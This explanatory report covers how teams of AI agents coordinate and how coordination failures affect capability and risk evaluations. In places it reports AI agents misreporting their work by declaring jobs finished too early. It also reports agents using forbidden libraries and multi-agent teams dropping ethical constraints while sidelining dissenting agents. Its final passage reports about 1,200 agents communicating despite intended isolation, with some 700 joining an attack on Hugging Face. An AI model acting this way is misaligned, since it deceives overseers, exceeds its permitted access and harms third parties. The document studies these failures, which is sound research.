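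Liu and colleagues also prove that *s* can't exceed 1/2 in this model, because a vote among *b* agents multiplies a small edge by at most √b. If a single agent's β is 1/2 or more, a tree can't overtake it through this kind of growth.

These are strict results within a narrow model. Every agent votes on the same question, sends a single yes or no, and has only a small edge, and the correlation is the same in every layer. A team that divides reading among its members isn't really voting on one question, although Liu and colleagues argue that adjusted values of γ and ρ could represent such teams. A reviewer who explains an error conveys more than a yes or no, and the limit of 1/2 may not apply to such messages. In MAKER, software counted the votes, so no coordinator had to fit them into its context.

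The tests of the theory are also limited. Liu and colleagues simulated agents that followed the model's own assumptions, and the results matched their equations, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that the theory describes real teams. Liu and colleagues also consider the results of Kim and colleagues consistent with the theory, but this is weak support because they didn't estimate β, γ or ρ for those teams and so couldn't predict their scores. They present the theory as a way to find out what limits a team's performance, not as a source of exact predictions.

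### How fast the costs grow

Hierarchy can slow the growth of coordination delays. In the earlier example, 100 workers finished 1.7 times as fast as one agent because the lead agent dealt with them one after another. Suppose the lead agent deals with ten coordinators, who work in parallel and each deal with ten workers. The delay is then 20 × 0.005 instead of 99 × 0.005, because the lead agent makes ten contacts and each coordinator makes ten more. The team works about 4.8 times as fast as one agent. Information can also be lost at the extra layer, so the gain depends on accurate messages.

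Modular design reduces how much information agents need to exchange. Heng notes that two agents can safely work in parallel if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. If the agents in the shop example had agreed that `load_price` always returns cents, neither would have needed to know how the other wrote its code. Someone still has to choose and maintain such agreements, and some tasks can't be divided well.

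Sharing information selectively can greatly reduce how much agents have to read. Suppose 100 agents each write 2,000 tokens. If every agent reads everything the others write, each reads 198,000 tokens, which almost fills a 200,000-token context. If they work in ten groups of ten and each group sends the others one 2,000-token summary, each agent reads 36,000 tokens. In Heng's simulation of 200 purchasing projects, a program that selected only the information needed to check each purchase made no errors, at 28% of the cost of sharing everything.

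Brooks's law may also apply less strongly to language models than to people. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours to read a record of 100,000 words, while a model can process it in minutes or less. A developer can copy an agent's entire context into a new instance, which then needs no training by its colleagues. In the text games with hidden rules, a complete record was enough to replace that training. But copied contexts still take up space, and copies that start with the same mistaken belief are poor checks on each other.

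Even when agents can't avoid losing time to coordination, their total output needn't be low. Suppose 100 agents work on a long list of separate jobs, and each loses 0.5% of its time for every colleague it has. Each then has about half its time left for work, so together they produce about 50 times as much as one agent. Adding more agents would not increase this total. With the same value of *c*, 100 agents finished the single job in the earlier example only 1.7 times as fast as one agent. If each agent instead lost a constant 30% of its time, 100 agents would produce 70 times as much as one, and output would keep rising as more joined.

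The limit on what extra agents can add is probably low when most steps depend on the previous one, as in crafting a stone wall in PlanCraft. Extra agents would save little time on such a task even if exchanging messages took no time or compute. These arguments don't show that the limit is low for tasks with many separable parts, because the overhead that remains even with ideal agents can be small relative to what the additional agents produce.

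## What better models, training and shared records repair

Developers can try to reduce the avoidable losses by changing the harness, training models to work in teams, or using generally more capable models. Small changes to a harness have had moderate effects. Better instructions closed 38% of the gap in the split puzzles, and a new workflow raised the number of programs ChatDev finished from 8 to 13 out of 32. In 2026, several companies went much further, running dozens or hundreds of agents on a single program.

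### Task lists and owners

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tried to build a web browser with agents of equal rank. The agents recorded who was working on what in a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents kept the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then dropped the lock and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the file since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents still picked small, safe tasks, and none took on the hard parts.

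Locks worked better in an Anthropic project in which 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how an agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared Git repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Each task had its own lock, so agents with different tasks didn't wait for each other. Git also enforced the locks, whereas Cursor's agents could ignore theirs. But for much of the project, the compiler agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from, so the locks may explain only part of the difference.

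Cursor moved to a hierarchy instead. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes two versions that failed before one worked. In one, a planner wrote the whole plan in advance, so the team couldn't adjust to new problems and had to wait for its slowest worker. In the other, a single lead agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged all the work. It sometimes stopped launching workers, did the work itself or declared the job finished too early.

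In the version Cursor kept, a planner writes no code. It divides the goal into parts and can hand a part to a subplanner, which may divide it again. Workers each complete one task in their own copy of the code and don't talk to each other. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a handoff that covers what it did, what it found, where it departed from the task and any concerns. The planner can use these details to revise its plan, which a bare report of success would not allow.

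Cursor also removed some checks. An agent that inspected every merge became a bottleneck once hundreds of workers depended on it. Requiring every change to be error-free also slowed work, because many agents rushed to fix the same typo and overwrote each other's corrections. Cursor therefore let small errors stand until another agent fixed them, and Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady. This approach is better suited to errors that a compiler detects than to plausible wrong results that no tool flags. Lin recommends a clean-up pass before release.

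### Shared records in Cursor's second harness

In July 2026, Cursor compared its old harness with a new one by having each rewrite SQLite, a widely used database program, in Rust from SQLite's 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* lists the failures that Cursor tried to repair.

| Failure | Remedy in the new harness |
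|---|---|
| Two planners unknowingly build the same component in different ways | Planners make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches decide the same question |
| Two planners keep reversing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and dependent code carries a reference to them |
| Workers overwrite a conflicting change or abandon their own | A separate agent resolves the conflict for both sides |
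| Many agents add to one file until it becomes too large | A worker flags the file, the system blocks new changes, and another agent splits it |
| Agents avoid changing central code even when it needs a change | An agent may make the change and leave a comment with its reasons |

The compiler checks the references to shared decisions. In the shop example, a document could record that `load_price` returns cents, and the delivery code would refer to that entry. If a planner replaced the entry, the old reference could stop the program from compiling, and an agent would have to recheck the delivery code. A mismatch that Git would merge without warning then becomes a visible error, provided someone recorded the decision.

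The new harness also gives every agent the index of a Field Guide, a folder in which agents save lessons for later agents. The guide's length is limited, so agents must choose which lessons to keep. For reviews, Cursor combined agents that saw different material, such as a worker's full record, only its output or only the code, and also tried different models. Varying reviewers is a way to make their errors less correlated. Lin suspects that this contributed much to the quality of the result, but did not measure its effect separately.

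The next table shows the results. The scores cover four combinations of models, and "Grok 4.5" means that this model filled every role.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries answered correctly by the four-hour cutoff | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Merge conflicts with Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file with Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
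| Lines of code with a Fable 5 planner | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of code with an Opus 4.8 planner | 19,013 | 4,645 |

Both harnesses used the same models and had the same amount of time, so this is good evidence that a harness can greatly reduce duplicated and conflicting work. Cursor introduced the remedies together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The harnesses' final scores differed less than the code they produced. All four runs with the new harness eventually passed every test. The old harness also passed every test with the Fable 5 planner, and it reached 97% with the Opus 4.8 planner.

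Most of the fall in conflicts came from agents making far fewer changes. With Grok 4.5, the old harness produced 68,000 sets of changes in two hours, about 70 times the pace of the new one. If the new run kept its pace, it made about 1,900 in four hours, and conflicts per set of changes fell from about 1 to at most 0.5.

Lin also concludes that a strong planner can leave most of the work to cheaper models. The workers cost $411 when Opus 4.8 planned for Composer 2.5, and $9,373 when GPT-5.5 did both jobs. But according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, Composer 2.5 performs about as well as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks and costs much less per token. The saving is therefore weak evidence that a good plan makes up for less capable workers.

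### One model in five arrangements

A more controlled study found much smaller effects from the arrangement of agents. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate probabilities for 100 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Every arrangement had the same tools, the same prompts apart from role instructions, and a limit of 1,500 output tokens per call. Web search was off, but agents could see the market price.

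The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages in sequence | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Independent agents, averaged | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
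| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |
| Market price alone | 0.152 | – | – |

None of the differences between arrangements was statistically significant, even before correction for the ten comparisons. Total computation varied more than threefold across them. The study's introduction describes the token budget per question as constant, but its method explicitly lets that budget vary. Independent agents did about as well as the orchestrated team with a third of the computation.

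Discussion can go wrong on individual questions. Four arrangements estimated the probability that an actress would receive an award nomination at between 83% and 87%, close to the market price. The agents that had to agree settled on 35%, and she was nominated. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted that forced agreement would make forecasts less informative, and the overall scores weakly support this.

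The small differences in the forecasting study don't contradict Cursor's large ones. All the forecasting agents had access to the same information and none edited shared files, so there were few coordination problems for a better arrangement to fix. The study also has no single agent for comparison, so it doesn't measure a coordination gap.

### Training a lead agent to delegate

In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI predicted that fixed roles and elaborate prompts would give way to models that developers train to start and coordinate other instances. It expected laboratories to announce such models within a year or two. Epoch AI compared the elaborate prompts to the advice to "think step by step", which models needed less once training had improved their reasoning. It also warned that teams of agents cost more than a single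 agent and offer large gains only on tasks whose parts need little shared context.

Training could improve several of the lead agent's choices. Under the definition in *SwarmBench* (2026), the lead agent gives each new subagent a role, a model, a set of tools and its own context. It also decides how many subagents to start and which ones work at the same time.

Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and makes the choices in better attempts more likely. A simple version compares each attempt with others on the same task:

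advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If two of four attempts succeed and a success earns 1 point, the successful ones have an advantage of 0.5 and the others −0.5. If all four succeed, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

When agents are rewarded for a joint result, it is hard to tell which choices contributed to it. If a lead agent writes four briefs in a successful attempt, and one is so vague that the worker contributes nothing, the reward still makes all four more likely. In a failed attempt, training may discourage a good brief because the worker misread its source. Repeating the run with only one brief changed would help, but success also varies by chance. If a better brief raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, a researcher would need nearly 400 runs with each version to detect the difference reliably. Training can instead average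 over many tasks, but this takes a lot of computation.

The training reward can also lead a model to delegate too much or too little. Rewarding the lead agent for starting workers encourages it to create unnecessary tasks for them. Rewarding only the final answer can discourage delegation if the model's early attempts to delegate go badly.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained the lead agent of its Kimi K2.5 system with a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes a measure called critical steps, which distinguishes real parallel progress from parallel work that only adds steps. The name resembles "critical path", the project-planning term for the longest chain of dependent steps.

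Suppose a lead agent takes 5 steps, and three workers then take 10, 12 and 30 steps in parallel. The critical path is 35 steps, although the team takes 57 in total. Splitting the longest job into two 15-step jobs shortens the path to 20. Adding a worker with a pointless 8-step job to the original team leaves the path at 35. A reward for a shorter path therefore favours useful division over extra workers, but it doesn't measure whether the result is correct.

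According to the survey, Kimi K2.5 can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and its successor K2.6 up to 300 and 4,000. These limits do not measure how much the training improved results. The survey found no other company system with public documentation of training to delegate, and Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce Kimi's training. Epoch AI correctly predicted that a developer would train a model to delegate. However, fixed roles persist in Cursor's swarm, which still separates planners from workers.

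Training a leader also does not settle how agents without one should work together. Anthropic observes that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals.

### Knowing what a partner knows

CooperBench runs failed most often because an agent knew its partner's plan but wrote code as if the partner's work would not exist. Training might address this more directly if it rewarded agents for considering what others know. Ishfaq and Melo (2026) tried to build training exercises of this kind in *ToMAS*, using the failed runs behind MAST.

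One exercise comes from a run in which a supervisor handled account passwords when the Spotify agent needed an access token. The model is given the conversation up to the mistake and has to identify what the Spotify agent needs and what the supervisor should do next. In another exercise, a programming agent writes a time in hours and minutes, but the scheduling program accepts only a whole hour. The model has to identify what the testing agent should check.

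Ishfaq and Melo examined 242 runs labeled as misalignment between agents, after excluding 258 runs by AG2 teams in which the partner only executed code and had no knowledge to take into account. Only 39 of the 242 (16%) yielded a clear exercise of this kind. The others included repetitive loops and conflicts caused by the framework's settings. This supports the earlier conclusion that the misalignment labels cover many different problems. The 16% does not measure how often ignorance of a partner's knowledge causes failure, because a run also had to contain enough evidence for a definite answer.

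The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on the 39 exercises. On 28 new questions, the trained and untrained models gave identical answers, and the scoring program accepted the same two. The training had barely changed the model's weights because the learning rate was too low. Rewards during training were misleading, rising from 0.417 at step 50 to 0.875 at step 200 in one run and falling from 0.417 to 0.125 in another. The scoring program also counted shared words rather than checking whether an answer was right.

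The pilot therefore shows that researchers can make such exercises, but it does not show whether practising them helps, as Ishfaq and Melo acknowledge. They also cite tests in which models correctly answered over 80% of questions about a shared environment, but under 40% of questions that required them to model a partner's knowledge. In other tests, leading models could state what a partner believed but still failed every hard task that required them to act on that knowledge. So rewarding correct statements about a partner may have little effect on what an agent does.

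### The compiler, the browser and the Bun port

Reports on three large projects show how much people still did to make teams of agents work. In one, Bun co-founder Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used instances of Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust.

| | C compiler | Web browser | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who divided the work | The agents, through task locks | Planners and subplanners | Sumner, into four groups of 16 agents |
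| What checked it | Test suites and an established compiler | A judge agent at first, later the planners and workers | Two reviewing agents per set of changes, then the Rust compiler and Bun's tests |
| What broke | All agents worked on the same bug, and new features broke old ones | An early design could not grow into a full browser | Nothing compiled after the translation |
| What people did | Wrote tests and tools for feedback | Redesigned the harness and rewrote the instructions | Read the agents' output and had Claude change the procedure |

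The compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. Its 100,000 lines of code can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. The agents could easily work in parallel while many separate tests were failing. But building the kernel was one large job, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC, an established compiler. The test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the cause was among the files compiled with the agents' compiler, and the test could narrow it down further. Each agent could therefore look for a different bug in different files. Some pairs of files still failed only in combination, and finding those took another method. Carlini could divide the work this way only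 because a correct compiler already existed.

The agents' compiler still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on common PC processors, and the programs it produces run slower than GCC's do with all optimisations off. Near the end, new features often broke older ones. Stricter automatic tests helped, but attempts to fix the remaining limitations still broke working parts.

In the browser project, hundreds of agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. Cursor's staff didn't intervene during the final run, but they had changed the instructions between runs. Agents told to implement the official specifications had spent time on obscure features. They had also used outside libraries in a browser they were meant to build from scratch, until a later prompt listed the forbidden ones. Lin attributes such results to faults in the instructions, which did more harm as the number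 of agents and the amount of computation grew.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how the 64 agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Sumner had barred them from running slow commands, including Cargo, the tool that builds Rust programs. This let them work quickly, but they couldn't check whether their code compiled. Reviewing agents had examined every set of changes, yet about 1,600 compiler errors remained, and agents needed another 12 hours to fix them. The reviews may have caught many other mistakes, but they missed many that the compiler would have found.

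Bun's tests contain a million assertions, or individual checks, and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they could check whether the new version behaved like the old one. Sumner, quoted in Willison (2026), says he spent most of the project's 11 days reading the workflows' output for problems and having Claude correct the procedure. The Decoder puts the cost at about $165,000. By 19 July 2026, Willison had found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed version of Claude Code, which is good evidence that the new Bun is in everyday use.

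A port also removes much of the need to coordinate, because the existing program settles most of the design. Anthropic reports that individual developers used similar methods to move ten code packages to other languages within a month. Developers writing new software seldom have a complete program to work from and a million checks to run.

None of these projects compared the team with a single agent that had the same budget. When Cursor earlier asked Opus 4.5 to build the browser alone, the model lost track of the work and reported success too early, but it had a simpler harness and far less computation than the team. The projects are strong evidence that teams can finish large programs under favourable conditions, but only weak evidence about whether dividing the work helped or hurt. The companies that reported the projects also sell the models or tools involved.

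### Gaps across model generations

Carlini gave the compiler project to several generations of Claude. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that compiled Linux. This progress may have little to do with coordination, since a team can improve because its members do and still fall short of an agent working alone by the same percentage.

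The following comparisons include a single agent. The first three rows come from CooperBench and the others from an experiment by Anthropic.

| Test | Model | One agent | Team | Share of solo score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, messages only | GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Programming, messages only | GPT-5.5 | 48% | 26% | 46% |
| Programming, shared repository | GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 9% |
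| Facts divided among four agents | Other models tested | near 100% | 17–36% | about 64–83% |
| Facts divided among four agents | Claude Mythos 5 | near 100% | about 85% | about 15% |

In the programming tasks, whose scoring was not identical throughout, a shared repository reduced the loss and a newer model did not.

In Anthropic's experiment, each group of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option. Each agent also held facts of its own, and the group needed these to recognise the right one. The agents voted after a discussion. Anthropic ran 400 such episodes with each model.

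With most models, groups did worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts favored the wrong choice and the discussion didn't correct for that. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. With every model, a single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right, so the difference can't be explained by Mythos 5 being better at solving the problem alone. This is the clearest evidence that coordination can improve with a new model, but it comes from one company and one kind of decision, and the scores show a single large jump rather than steady progress.

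Anthropic also tested whether agents recognise an unreliable source. An agent had to choose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Mythos 5 remained right about 85% of the time as the lies became more frequent, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Telling agents to trust each other more would help in the earlier experiment, where a group with divided facts had to listen to a lone dissenter, but would do harm in this one, where the agent had to discount a lone dissenter.

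Greater skill doesn't make copies of a model behave differently from each other, either. In another Anthropic experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Without a way to coordinate, many of them started programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a common forum where agents can agree on rules, although it expects the result to depend on the agents' prompts and motives as well as the model.

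Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence". Its results only partly support this, since its strongest model did far better than weaker ones when facts were divided among agents. The results from the fantasy game fit the conclusion better, because most of the newer models avoided conflicts by hardly working together.

Newer models can also work badly in an existing harness. Lin had planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild SQLite, but the model reacted more strongly to the literal wording of prompts and went into runaway loops that no other model had shown. Cursor had no time to adapt the prompts, so it used the older GPT-5.5. The harness still mattered with the later GPT-6.1 Sol. Its notes in Liu's text games improved greatly once it could reread the earlier rounds.

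## How coordination failures distort measurements of many instances

A risk assessment evaluates whether an AI model could cause severe harm, through misuse or its own actions. Most of the evidence comes from tests of one agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, describes a process that begins with capability evaluations of individual models, which test whether a model crosses Anthropic's thresholds for catastrophic risks. The results also inform longer reports on the risks of all the company's models.

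A single instance can be enough to cross some thresholds. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon would be dangerous even if only one copy were running. Another threshold, whether AI dramatically speeds up AI research, depends on what all the instances in a laboratory achieve together, so testing one agent gives only part of the answer.

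A simple formula connects one agent's result with a claim about many:

total useful output = N × q × u

The useful output of a group of instances is *N* × *q* × *u*, where *N* is the number of instances, *q* is what one instance produces alone, and *u* is a factor for how much of their work remains useful when combined. A test of one instance measures *q*, the available computing power limits *N*, and coordination determines *u*. Multiplying *q* by *N* alone assumes that *u* is 1. It is lower when instances duplicate or undo each other's work, and it can be higher when they build tools that help the others.

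### What 100 instances produce

Suppose one instance makes 10 pieces of a program a day. By simple multiplication, 100 instances make 1,000. But if 20% of these duplicate other pieces, only 800 are left, and if 30% of those don't fit with the rest, the team has 560 useful pieces:

useful output = Nq(1 − d)(1 − m)

Here, *d* is the share of duplicates and *m* is the share of the remaining pieces that don't fit. The estimate of 1,000 is 79% too high.

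If a better harness halved both rates, to 10% and 15%, the same 100 instances would make 765 useful pieces (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.85), or 37% more. An evaluator who had reported 560 as the most that 100 instances of this model could make would have underestimated their capability by 27%.

The rates can also change with the number of instances. Suppose the program has 2,150 possible pieces, and each instance picks pieces at random without seeing what the others have picked. In the table, the share of pieces that don't fit stays at 30%.

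| Instances | Pieces made | Different pieces | Useful pieces | Useful pieces per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 98 | 68 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 800 | 560 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,130 | 1,491 | 1.5 |

An evaluator who tested only ten instances would find about 2% duplicates. Scaling up that result would give 6,800 useful pieces for 1,000 instances, more than four times the correct figure. Real agents may duplicate work sooner, because copies of a model tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a compiler that can compile itself or a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images), even though they could have told each other what they were building.

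A shared task list would prevent the duplicates in this example, but 1,000 instances would then run out of pieces to make. The number of separate tasks can therefore limit output even when coordination is perfect.

### Why estimates can be too low

An evaluator who never tests a team of agents may underestimate what many instances of a model can do. In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, the independent agents found less than 10% of those that the independent and coordinated agents found in total. The coordinated agents had a larger budget and searched a wider area, which may account for much of the difference, but the result still shows that one way of running a model can reveal only a small part of what the model can find.

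OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests of whether the model could speed up AI research. In one, the model looks for bugs in real experiments, and in another, it improves the training of a small language model on a single processor. The card describes one model or agent working on each task. OpenAI concluded that Astra doesn't reach its "High" threshold for self-improvement. A group of agents trying many ideas in parallel might speed up research more than these tests suggest, but a laboratory would have to test this separately.

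Even when evaluators test a team, a weak harness can lower its score. In CooperBench, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents that could coordinate only by sending messages solved less than half as many programming tasks as pairs with a leader. That restriction is reasonable in a study of communication, but it makes the score a poor estimate of what a company could do with the model.

Results also go out of date when developers build better harnesses, as Cursor did for its programming agents. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound, partly because longer runs or a different harness could bring out more ability. Evaluators can retest an older model when a much better harness appears, or allow for one in advance. A new model can also make a team result obsolete. Claude Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities in a coordinated search, while Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 in the same kind of search.

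### Why estimates can be too high

Repeated attempts can make a system look more useful than it is. Suppose an agent solves a task in 30% of its attempts, and its failures are independent. If it makes four attempts, there is a 76% chance that at least one succeeds. An evaluator with an answer key can always pick out a correct attempt, but a user often can't. If a reviewer picks out a correct attempt in 60% of the cases where one exists, the user gets a correct answer only about 46% of the time.

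Astra's results include both best-of-several and average scores. When the best of four separate runs counted, the model solved 99.2% of a set of software analysis challenges, compared with 68.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Irregular tested Astra on ten longer scenarios. The model solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

In security, the score for the best of several attempts can be more relevant, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it failed. Users get no such signal from a legal opinion or a research plan, so for those tasks the best attempt shows what the model can write, but not what a user would end up with.

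Evaluators can also credit teamwork for a gain that came from using more tokens. Comparing the team with a single agent on the same token budget guards against this, provided that the single agent can use that budget productively.

The choice of tasks can also exaggerate a team's value. Evaluators often use web searches and searches for software bugs, which are easy to divide. Kim and colleagues' orchestrated teams did much better than a single agent on financial analysis but much worse on planning, so a result from one kind of work may not predict whether a team will do better or worse than a single agent on another.

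Leaked answers are another problem with public tests. Anthropic later corrected the BrowseComp results in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, after an improved check flagged unintended solutions that the first check had missed, 3 for the single agent and 11 for the team. A team that opens more pages may be more likely to find a leaked answer, though the numbers are too small to establish this.

Anthropic marked the single agent's three answers wrong without rerunning the questions. It reran the team's 11 questions with the leaks removed, and the team solved eight. The corrected scores were 83.73% for the single agent and 86.57% for the team. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the team's lead would have been about 2.2 points instead of 2.8. Rerunning the questions is a fair remedy, but the single agent should have had a second try too.

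### Team tests in system cards

The system card for Claude Opus 5 compares a single agent with two kinds of team. In the first, five or ten peers all see the full task and exchange messages, and one of them coordinates and submits the answer. In the second, a lead agent starts as many subagents as it wants. The subagents see only the lead's instructions, but they keep running and can message each other.

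| | BrowseComp | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find obscure facts on the web | Rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation |
| Token limit for a single agent | Up to 10 million | 1 million |
| Token limit for each agent in a team | 1 million | 1 million |
| Best score | Ten peers, 93.6% | A lead with subagents |
| Speed | Five peers 5.6 times and ten peers 5.9 times as fast as one agent | Five peers 2.2 times as fast in reaching a score of 0.6 |

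On BrowseComp, the ten peers scored 3.1 points higher than the best single agent, so the share of unsolved questions fell by about a third. Every team at least matched the best single agent. Costs rose with the number of agents, and Anthropic concludes that teams reach a given score faster but at a higher price.

This is good evidence that more agents can make productive use of a larger token budget on web research, but weaker evidence that dividing the work is efficient. With ten agents, the team's total limit of 10 million tokens equalled the largest single-agent limit, though the team and the single agent may have used different amounts. On ProgramBench, five agents could use five times as many tokens as the single agent, and Anthropic attributes the gain in speed to parallel work and higher token use.

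On BrowseComp, five agents finished 5.6 times as fast as one. Five agents that divide a fixed amount of work perfectly can be at most five times as fast, so this result suggests that the team did less total work than the single agent. One possible reason is that each team member had to stop at 1 million tokens, while the single agent could continue to 10 million. Adding five more agents made little difference to speed.

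Anthropic calculated each agent's time from its tokens and tool use, then took the time of the slowest agent. Unlike timing the runs with a clock, this removes differences caused by busy servers. The description of the method doesn't specify whether time spent waiting for a message counts. If it doesn't count, the method can make a team look faster than it is. For example, if one agent works for 10 minutes and another then needs 10 minutes to build on the result, the user waits 20 minutes but the calculated time is only 10.

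Both tests also suit teams because a web search is easy to divide and the original program in ProgramBench already determines what the parts have to do. Anthropic used a pre-release version of the model and recommends the scores only for comparing harnesses. It reports them in the chapter on general capabilities, separately from the evaluations of catastrophic risk.

In a risk evaluation, OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 subagents to test how well it could attack well-protected software without human guidance. The system found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to rate Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity. The result shows that the system could do the task, but OpenAI describes no equivalent run without subagents, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

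In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a broader criticism, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Anderson argues that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. A group can have abilities that none of its members has, and testing one agent can't show how a large group would develop over time. The only exceptions he names in system cards are the "basic" tests in the Opus 5 card and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete to make money.

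That count is slightly too low, because the Opus 4.6 card already included a team on BrowseComp, and the Astra card with its 64 subagents appeared a week after his article. His main point still holds for large groups, since a test with ten peers can't show what happens with several hundred. Anderson also doubts that Anthropic's vulnerability search is a good guide to real attacks. An agent working alone can find a flaw in one part of the code, but he thinks an attack would benefit more from coordination. If so, the search would underestimate what a coordinated group could do.

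### Teams that drop a constraint

A team can also score higher by ignoring a requirement that a single agent would have respected. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethical ones. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

In ten of the tasks, a client asked an AI consultancy for a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one of them wrote the proposal. The single agent was the same model, instructed to simulate a discussion among the same roles.

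The other two tasks required software. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, in a dataset where false stories were more popular. The other had to decide which intensive care patients should be treated for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

A language model graded the proposals for business value and adherence to Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. For the software, the researchers measured views and costs, and counted false articles and missed cases of sepsis. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1.

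| Task | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better for the business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. In the consultancy, part of the difference came from refusals, which scored high on ethics and low on business and were more common among single agents. When the researchers removed refusals, the ethics gap fell only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found an ethics gap, with an average of 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams.

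The records point to familiar coordination failures. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, rarely considered ethics because their part of the task didn't mention it. Some agents objected, but other agents ignored them and stopped including them in emails. In the software teams, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without looking for conflicts. A test that measured only profit or views would have counted the result as a success for teamwork.

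The gap depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task but stayed the same for news recommendations. There was a similarly large gap with Claude Sonnet 4 but no consistent gap with two GPT models. With GPT-5-mini, teams were much less effective than single agents, partly because the model often failed to send emails in the required format. That result measures how well the model works with this harness, and a simpler message format might have changed it.

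Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and different structures, and found that size and structure made little difference to the gap. They chose tasks with a built-in conflict, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary teams behave worse than single agents. The single programming agents could take more steps to make up for working alone, but this doesn't guarantee that they had the same token budget as the teams. Still, the study is good evidence that an evaluator can't assume a group will refuse the same requests as one of its members.

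### Instances that do not stay separate

Instances can act together even without an approved way to communicate, so an assessment that assumes they will act separately may be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that communicated with each other although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack.

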